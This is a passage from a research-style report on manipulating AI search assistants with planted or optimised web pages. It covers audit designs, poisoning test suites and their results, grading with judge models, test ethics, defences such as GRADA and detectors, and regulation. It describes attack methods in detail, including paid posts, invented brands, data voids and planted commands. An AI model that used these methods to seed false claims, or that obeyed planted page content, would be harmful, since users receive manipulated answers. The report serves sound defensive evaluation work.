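A low citation rate on a popular subject can therefore help a manipulator more than a high rate on a subject few people ask about. The last row is the least certain because it rests on five answers. If those answers all concerned one or two subjects, another sample of 20 subjects might have produced none.

Published costs need the same care. The $14 that Liu and colleagues paid a vendor is the price of one success, not an average. Guerra and colleagues spent $1,080 on their study and got 144 citing answers, or $7.50 each, but that figure includes the cost of running the experiment.

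The organisation can fairly conclude that, in the month of the test, a firm with ordinary accounts could get this assistant to cite new false pages often on subjects nobody else covers, sometimes on contested subjects, and rarely on popular ones. It can't conclude whether the fake test helped, how the assistant would treat false medical advice, or how many users have seen such pages.

### Publishing a page or inserting it

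Instead of publishing the test page online, a researcher can insert it into the assistant's search results, much as Zhang and colleagues inserted comments. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) chose this method because manipulating real search rankings could harm other users. Only the model under test receives the false page, so a researcher can study dangerous subjects such as medical treatments. The researcher can also save the search results and give every model exactly the same sources, which is impossible on the live web.

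This method measures only the effect a page has once it is retrieved, because the researcher decides where the page ranks. It also requires control of the search tool, which is why Dong and colleagues left out closed commercial products.

An auditor could combine the two tests by multiplying their rates. If the search returned a new post for 10% of questions in live tests on harmless subjects, and an inserted health page misled the model in 30% of answers, the estimate for a live health page would be 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. This is only a rough guide because it assumes that the search is no stricter about health than about harmless subjects, which may well be wrong.

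### Ready-made test suites

Several groups have built test sets of inserted pages that anyone with access to a model can run. SafeSearch has 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: hidden commands, harmful advice, biased content, advertising and misinformation. For each case, a language model writes one unreliable page, and the test program adds it after five real Google results. If the model being tested searches again, the later results contain no inserted page.

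Dong and colleagues tested 17 models in three kinds of search system, and the rate of unsafe answers depended almost as much on the system as on the model. GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer in 90.5% of trials when it was given the search results, 77.8% when it could run its own searches, and 57.4% in a deep-research system. The lowest rate was 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 running its own searches. Of the five risks tested, misinformation led to unsafe answers most often. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

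The rates also depend on how the researchers selected the cases. They kept a case only if the false page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, and that model answered safely without the page. This removes cases that could never work, but it means the 90.5% applies to pages already known to work on one model. Dong and colleagues say the rates show susceptibility under controlled conditions, not how often assistants fail in use.

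Researchers also put 1,000 health questions to a model with and without search, this time without planting a page. The model's yes-or-no position changed in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. An auditor who counts every bad answer as a successful attack would therefore include some caused by ordinary search results.

Shah and Ozgur went further and invented an entire web of 15,476 articles on 77 sites, so a model can't answer any of their benchmark's 587 questions from memory. When they put one false article at the top of the first search's results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though the true articles were still available and the model could make up to 100 tool calls. This is close to a worst case, because a language model wrote each false article to contradict the right answer, and few manipulators can count on ranking first.

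*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes a smaller test suite, with 44 questions in four subject areas and 13 models. The choice of model affected vulnerability more than anything else. In a further test, where endorsing the planted content meant issuing a command to install software, models that had seemed similarly resistant behaved differently from one another. A ranking based on recommendations may therefore not hold for an assistant that can take actions.

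Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed test suite in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They added 770 false pages about 154 invented brands to 72,039 real pages, and put 120 shopping questions to ten models that could search and open pages. Each brand's false claim stayed the same across three levels of sophistication: pages that only asserted it, pages that worked it into guides and reviews, and pages that supported it with fake ratings, certificates and reports. The table shows how often four of the models recommended an invented brand they had come across.

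| Model | Plain assertion | Guides and reviews | Apparent evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% |

Apparent evidence made the false claim much more effective with Opus 4.8 but not with Kimi K3, so if a test uses only one style of page, that choice could determine which model looks more vulnerable. The percentages exclude questions for which the model never saw an invented brand. They appear to be based on roughly 55 to 65 of the 120 questions, so the rates over all 120 would be about half as high. The percentages also count weak recommendations, such as calling a brand worth considering.

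Bi and colleagues also recorded where each answer went wrong. With the standard instructions, models that had seen the brand looked for and opened independent evidence about it in only about 2% of cases. An auditor who recorded only the final recommendation would have missed this.

These suites are useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses before release, but they can't replace a test of the deployed product, because the researchers supplied the search tool, the instructions and, in two of the suites, much or all of the web content.

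### Using a model to mark the answers

Reading more than a thousand answers is slow, so most researchers have a language model do some of the grading. A text search can find links and exact markers, but recognizing that an answer paraphrased a page takes a person or a language model.

The usual evidence that a judge works is its agreement with people, which exceeded 95% in SafeSearch. That rate is reassuring when unsafe answers are common, as they were there. It would be much weaker evidence in a live test where only 5% of answers repeat a false claim, because a judge that always answered "no" would also be right 95% of the time.

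Even a fairly good judge can distort a low rate. Suppose it catches 90% of the answers that repeat the claim and wrongly flags 3% of the others. If the true rate is 5%, it reports

0.90 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0735,

or 7.35%, almost half as much again. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

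Estimating how often a judge detects uncited use requires enough real examples of it. Guerra and colleagues compared four judges on 38 answers that didn't link to the test page, only three of which had used its content. Perplexity's model and Claude each missed one of the three. Even a judge that catches only 60% of such answers has more than a one-in-five chance of finding all three. The researchers chose ChatGPT and checked everything it flagged by hand, which removes false alarms but can't recover missed cases. Their count of five uncited uses may therefore be too low.

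The choice of judge also matters. In SafeSearch, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the false pages, judged the answers and was one of the models tested, although the researchers also tried other writers and judges. Shah and Ozgur avoided this overlap by using Claude Opus 4.1 to mark models from OpenAI. Bi and colleagues used two judges. One was told which brands were fake and marked how the model handled them, while the other wasn't told and marked the quality of the evidence and the answer. This keeps knowledge of the attack from influencing the quality marks, but both judges were GPT-5.5 and may make the same mistakes.

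In the gardening test, two people should mark a random sample of answers without knowing which had test pages. The sample has to include answers that the judge passed as clean, or the markers will find only the judge's false alarms and not its misses. The organisation should also set the scoring rules in advance, since Nimase and colleagues found that a different evaluation script could change a result fivefold.

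### The ethics of planting false pages

A live test uses real websites and assistants, and the other people who use them haven't agreed to take part. They may read the false page or get its claims from an assistant, and other websites may copy it. The invented disease bixonimania ended up in a medical journal, so a researcher can't assume that people will recognise that a page is a joke.

Choosing topics carefully removes most of the danger. Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics, public safety and anything aimed at vulnerable people. Guerra and colleagues included health and politics, but rejected an invented medical regimen and a claim about hidden side effects of vaccines. The remaining risk is hard to justify if an auditor could answer the same question with an inserted page, so the auditor should publish only what the question requires.

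Cleanup involves removing the test posts and checking whether assistants still use them. Liu and colleagues logged every post, removed those under their control within four weeks of each phase, and put a visible notice on any they could still edit. They then questioned all ten assistants again to see whether the material still appeared. They didn't have this control over the 13 posts they had bought, so they asked the vendor and the platforms to delete them and recorded which ones stayed online. Paying a vendor may be realistic, but testers lose control of the false pages.

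Labelling each test page would protect readers from the start, but it would also reveal the test to the assistant. The organisation could instead give the website's owner a list of the pages in advance, although moderators might then treat those pages differently. At the least, it should have someone outside the team review the plan and give that person the power to stop it.

Researchers disagree about what to publish afterwards. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all ten companies and withheld the templates for their posts, while Guerra and colleagues released their code and test pages. An auditor can usually publish what others need to check the result, including the design, numbers and scoring rules, without releasing a ready-made campaign.

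### What a company could let auditors see

Outside auditors depend on what companies reveal. Of the three assistants Guerra and colleagues tested, only ChatGPT showed which pages its search had returned, in data that its website sends to the browser. The researchers reported this to OpenAI as a possible vulnerability. OpenAI first classed the report as informational, then confirmed that it had exposed some internal details by mistake and began removing them. It deliberately keeps the queries, retrieved addresses and citations visible because the website uses them, but a redesign could end this access at any time.

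Missing records also limit tests of models. Bi and colleagues couldn't measure how often GPT-5.6 Sol's assessment of a fake brand changed, because the interface didn't show the text the model generated before its final answer.

The most useful concession a company could make would be to give an approved auditor a private copy of the product in which to insert pages. Dong and colleagues note that a company's own testers could already use their method this way. An outside auditor could then study false medical advice on the real system without putting it online. For each question, the company could also supply the search queries, the ranked candidates and the passages that reached the model, so that the auditor could tell whether a failure came from the search or from how the model judged the passages.

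Estimating how often the assistant cites manipulated pages in real use would require the company's help, because users' conversations are private. The auditor could give the company a list of pages known to be manipulated, and the company could return only the number of answers that cited each page and the total number of answers. This method would miss manipulated pages that nobody has identified.

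Such access would make it easier for a company to prepare for the test. The auditor should therefore keep the test pages secret until the test begins, and ask the public product some of the same harmless questions as the private copy. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the results from the private copy don't apply to the public product.

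## Defences and how well they have been tested

If a test shows that an assistant cites made-up gardening advice, its operator can change how the search picks pages, how the system ranks them, how the model reads them, or what the answer tells the user. Since 2025, researchers have published several defences for ranking and reading. Some stopped more than four in five attacks, but all of the results come from test systems, not working assistants.

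### Deciding which sites to trust

When an assistant retrieves sources, its operator could favour sites with a long history, limit how many pages come from one domain, and delay citing new posts on platforms where anyone can publish. These ideas seem to be untested as defences, as are the measures that *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* suggests. That study describes a "citation–governance gap", in which the operator chooses which websites to cite but another company controls who can post there.

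The live tests give some idea of what each measure could achieve. Favouring older sites would hinder a manipulator who has just registered a domain, but not the scammers who put false support numbers on hacked university websites. A limit per domain would make a false claim look less well supported but, judging by the Sohu test, wouldn't greatly reduce the number of affected answers. A one-week waiting period would have stopped Doubao from citing a paid post within an hour and a half of payment. It wouldn't have blocked the pages that Guerra and colleagues tested 25 days after publication, and it would delay a genuine warning about a dangerous product.

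### Comparing pages with one another

A planted page often resembles the question closely, because it has to appear in the search results, but has less in common with the other pages. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, used this difference to push planted pages down the ranking. Their method has four steps:

1. The search returns ten pages instead of the five that the model needs.
2. The system compares every pair of pages and gives the pair a weight, with a penalty for resembling the question:

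   weight = max(similarity of the two pages − 0.4 × [similarity of each page to the question, added together], 0)

3. Each page repeatedly passes its score to the pages it has links with, in proportion to the weights, until the scores settle. With *n* pages,

   score = 0.15/*n* + 0.85 × the scores received from other pages

4. The five pages with the highest scores go to the model.

Suppose a search returns three honest articles about weeds and one planted page. The honest articles have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.5 to the question. The planted page has a similarity of 0.35 to the articles and 0.9 to the question. The link between any two honest articles has a weight of 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4. For an honest article and the planted page, the formula gives 0.35 − 0.4 × 1.4, which is below zero, so they have no link. Each honest article ends up with a score of 0.25, and the planted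 page with 0.0375.

The table shows results for GPT-3.5-Turbo on three sets of questions. For each question, one planted page argued for a false answer. The table also includes keyword aggregation, an older defence in which the model answers from each page separately and the system combines the keywords of those answers.

| Question set | Attack success, no defence | With GRADA | With keyword aggregation | Correct answers without an attack, no defence | With GRADA | With keyword aggregation |
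|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | 55.7% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 48.0% |
| MS MARCO | 46.5% | 8.5% | 3.0% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 59.0% |
| HotpotQA | 59.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 64.3% | 50.0% | 68.3% |

Zheng and colleagues summarise the effect as a reduction of up to 80%, but a fall from 55.7% to 3.0% is a reduction of 95%. The main drawback appears on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several pages. Two pages that each supply half of an answer may have little in common, so GRADA can discard one of them.

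GRADA also assumes that planted pages are a minority. If three of the four pages in the example were near-copies of one false article, they would support each other and the honest page would get the score of 0.0375. The researchers suggest merging near-copies first, but a campaign could vary its wording. In a data void, there may be no honest pages to compare the planted ones with. GRADA is therefore much better suited to a well-covered question with one bad page than to the invented subjects on which most live tests succeeded.

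### Filters for suspicious text

A simpler approach is to look for signs of manipulation in each text. Nimase and colleagues tried two filters on the product descriptions from their comparison of attacks. One searched for 78 promotional words and phrases, such as "top choice". The other used a language model to judge whether the text was meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. Each flagged about 6% of the original descriptions, and together they flagged 10%.

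In the table, a gain of 1 means moving from last place to first. If a filter flagged a text, the researchers replaced it with the original, for a gain of 0.

| Method | Gain without a filter | After the model's check | After the keyword check | After both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
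| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Repeated-query search, Llama as writer | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Repeated-query search, Qwen as writer | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |

The two filters worked best on the near-gibberish that StealthRank produced, which had hardly affected the ranking even without them. Using both filters was worthwhile because each caught texts that the other missed, but some fluent text still kept about half its ranking gain. A third common check flags text that is hard for a language model to predict. It was useless against fluent writing, which was more predictable than the original texts.

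False alarms also varied by catalogue. A threshold that flagged 5% of the original descriptions in four datasets flagged 43% in another. StealthRank and the repeated-query search were both designed to avoid promotional words, but no attacker had seen the model's check. An attacker who had seen it might do better, since the rewriting instructions that Bagga and colleagues developed came to avoid most of a model's warnings.

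*SCI-Defense* (2026) describes another detector for product rankings. With the defence on, manipulated products reached the top three in 6.0% of 2,400 attacks. The test's Amazon products reached the top three 7.1% of the time when nobody attacked, so the attacks apparently no longer gave products an advantage.

### Detecting optimised pages

Detectors can also learn from examples of optimised pages. In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) compiled 3,200 texts on 400 questions, including 2,000 optimised by one of eight methods. The other 1,200 were human-written pages, copies in which an AI had only polished the language, and AI-written articles not intended to attract citations.

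Existing detectors often failed to distinguish optimisation from AI writing. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, wrongly flagged about four in five unoptimised AI-written articles. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 99% of pages with open attempts to steer the ranking, but only 4% of those optimised by hand.

Chu and colleagues trained a detector on pairs of texts to give a page a higher score after someone optimised it, but about the same score after an AI only polished it. The published scores imply that the detector caught about 92% of optimised texts. It wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary texts with a human original and 12% of ordinary texts written by an AI.

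The researchers then ran the detector on 10,095 pages that Google Search and a Gemini search tool had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 8.9% of them. The rate was 7.0% for pages last modified in 2024 and 16.4% for those last modified in 2026. The 8.9% may overstate how common optimisation is, because false alarms alone could produce it if all the ordinary pages were AI-written. Growth in AI writing could also explain some of the rise between 2024 and 2026. If one page in twenty were optimised and the ordinary pages resembled those in the test, nearly half of the flags would be wrong.

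*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports the best headline result, for a defence called GEO Defender. In each test, one of ten candidate pages was rewritten using one of seven methods, and the system passed five of the ten to the model. An attack succeeded if the answer used the rewritten page. GEO Defender trains the ranking system to place the original page, and another ordinary page, above the rewritten version. It also gives the model written lessons drawn from earlier successes and failures. The average attack success rate across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, fell from 50.3% to 6.2%. It also fell for four methods that the training examples didn't include.

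A fixed instruction to be wary of manipulated sources only lowered the average to 47.0%. On GPT-5.5, it reduced the use of both the rewritten page and ordinary pages by a fifth.

However, the rewrites in this test were meant to keep the original facts, so a "successful attack" could be an answer that uses a true and clearly written page. Since half the candidates reached the model, the page would probably have appeared in far more than 6% of answers without the rewrite. GEO Defender therefore seems to go beyond removing an unfair advantage and penalise a page for having been optimised. Li and colleagues say that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent, which a ranking system can't observe.

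### Stopping false claims instead

*Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) separates honest optimisation from misinformation, the distinction that matters more to users. For each of 247 queries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 optimised the same page twice, once keeping all the facts and once adding a false claim with invented support. A good defence should stop only the false version.

Without a defence, the attacks scored 55.7% on average across three open models, counting an answer that hedged the false claim as half a success. Two general safety filters, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3, lowered this only to 54.0% and 52.5%. These filters are designed to detect harmful or prohibited content, which does not include a false claim about lawn seed.

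Another defence had the model check whether its draft agreed with the retrieved pages. This check can't expose a false source, because a draft that repeats the source agrees with it. On Llama 4 the attack score fell to 0.4%, but the system also refused 98.4% of the questions for which nobody had altered a page.

The researchers' own detector, C-GEO Guard, did much better, lowering the average attack score by 48%, to 29.2%. It flagged about 2% of passages when the rewritten page was honest. The reduction fell to 32% when GPT-5.5 wrote the false pages from independently written instructions. The test did not include commercial assistants or attackers trying to avoid the detector.

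The same study warns that a filter can strengthen an attack by removing pages that contradict the false claim. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. When Granite Guardian was used as the filter for Llama 4, 74 answers got worse and 57 got better, yet the filter removed only about 17 of roughly 2,780 passages. Most of those changes must have had another cause, such as ordinary variation in the answers or the marking.

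### Instructions, confirmation and warnings

Developers can help a model resist planted commands by labelling web text as material to read rather than obey, and by training the model to respect the label. Neither step would stop the exaggerated claims that worked without any command in tests by Nestaas and colleagues.

A model could also look for independent confirmation before recommending an unfamiliar brand. Bi and colleagues found that models rarely do this unprompted. The closest defence that has been tested is keyword aggregation, which stopped most attacks. However, on two of the three question sets it gave noticeably fewer correct answers when there was no attack. It took about 12.6 seconds per question, compared with roughly one second for GRADA. It also doesn't check whether pages are independent. The $14 package included posts on five websites, which a system that only counts websites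 would treat as five confirmations.

When no other source confirms a claim, the assistant could say that the claim rests on one recent source. That would improve on the answers in tests by Guerra and colleagues, where most answers based on a false page carried no warning. A rule based on the number and age of the sources would be easy to apply, but it would also attach warnings to many true claims from small companies and local newspapers. It is unknown whether users would heed the warnings.

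### The cost to small publishers

A defence that wrongly flags an honest page harms a small company more than a famous one. ChatGPT can name a large internet provider from its training data even if a filter removes all of the provider's pages. An unknown company may depend on its own page to be mentioned at all. It is also more likely to have a new website and few independent articles confirming its claims. Almost every defence described here would therefore tend to favour established companies.

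Some of that preference is reasonable, because a long public record gives users something to check. But it would undo much of what Aggarwal and colleagues hoped GEO would do for small publishers. It would also increase the reward for hacking a trusted website or paying for a post on it. An operator could limit the damage by lowering a suspicious page's rank instead of removing it, and by letting publishers appeal. Tests of defences should report false alarms separately for small and new sites, because an overall average can hide a high rate for those sites.

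### Company rules and the law

Google now defines spam to include attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in its search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May 2026 and describes it as a clarification that adds no new rules. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to appear in AI answers.

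The rule gives Google a clear basis for enforcement, but it doesn't show how much manipulation Google catches. It also covers only Google's search, so it couldn't stop ChatGPT from using Yesilyurt's invented statistics.

Existing consumer law covers some of the same conduct. A 2024 US Federal Trade Commission rule bans businesses from creating or buying fake customer reviews, including ones written by AI. European Union law prohibits companies from paying for promotion in editorial content without disclosing it. Both rules apply to the publisher's conduct, whether or not an assistant repeats the content. Enforcing them is harder when the seller is anonymous or based abroad.

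Wen and colleagues, in their position paper on GEO, argue for rules that also apply to the assistant's answer. They cite an incident in China, recorded by the OECD's AI Incident Monitor in 2026, in which language models allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products after a campaign resembling GEO. Their proposals address two main risks. The first is concentration, where a small change in what an assistant retrieves can redirect many users' attention and rival sources have little chance to contest it. The second is commercial influence presented to users as evidence, without the label an advertisement would carry.

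Proposals include making answers easier to contest, providing disclosure that is rarely wrong, having outsiders audit whether commercial content materially influences what assistants say, and measuring how long a promoted source stays visible in working products. These proposals are untested, and disclosure looks the hardest to achieve. An assistant can't see an undisclosed payment in a page's text, and labels based on today's detectors could wrongly mark many honest publishers' pages as paid. Requiring GEO agencies and publishing platforms to declare paid posts would give the assistant better information, at least about those that comply.
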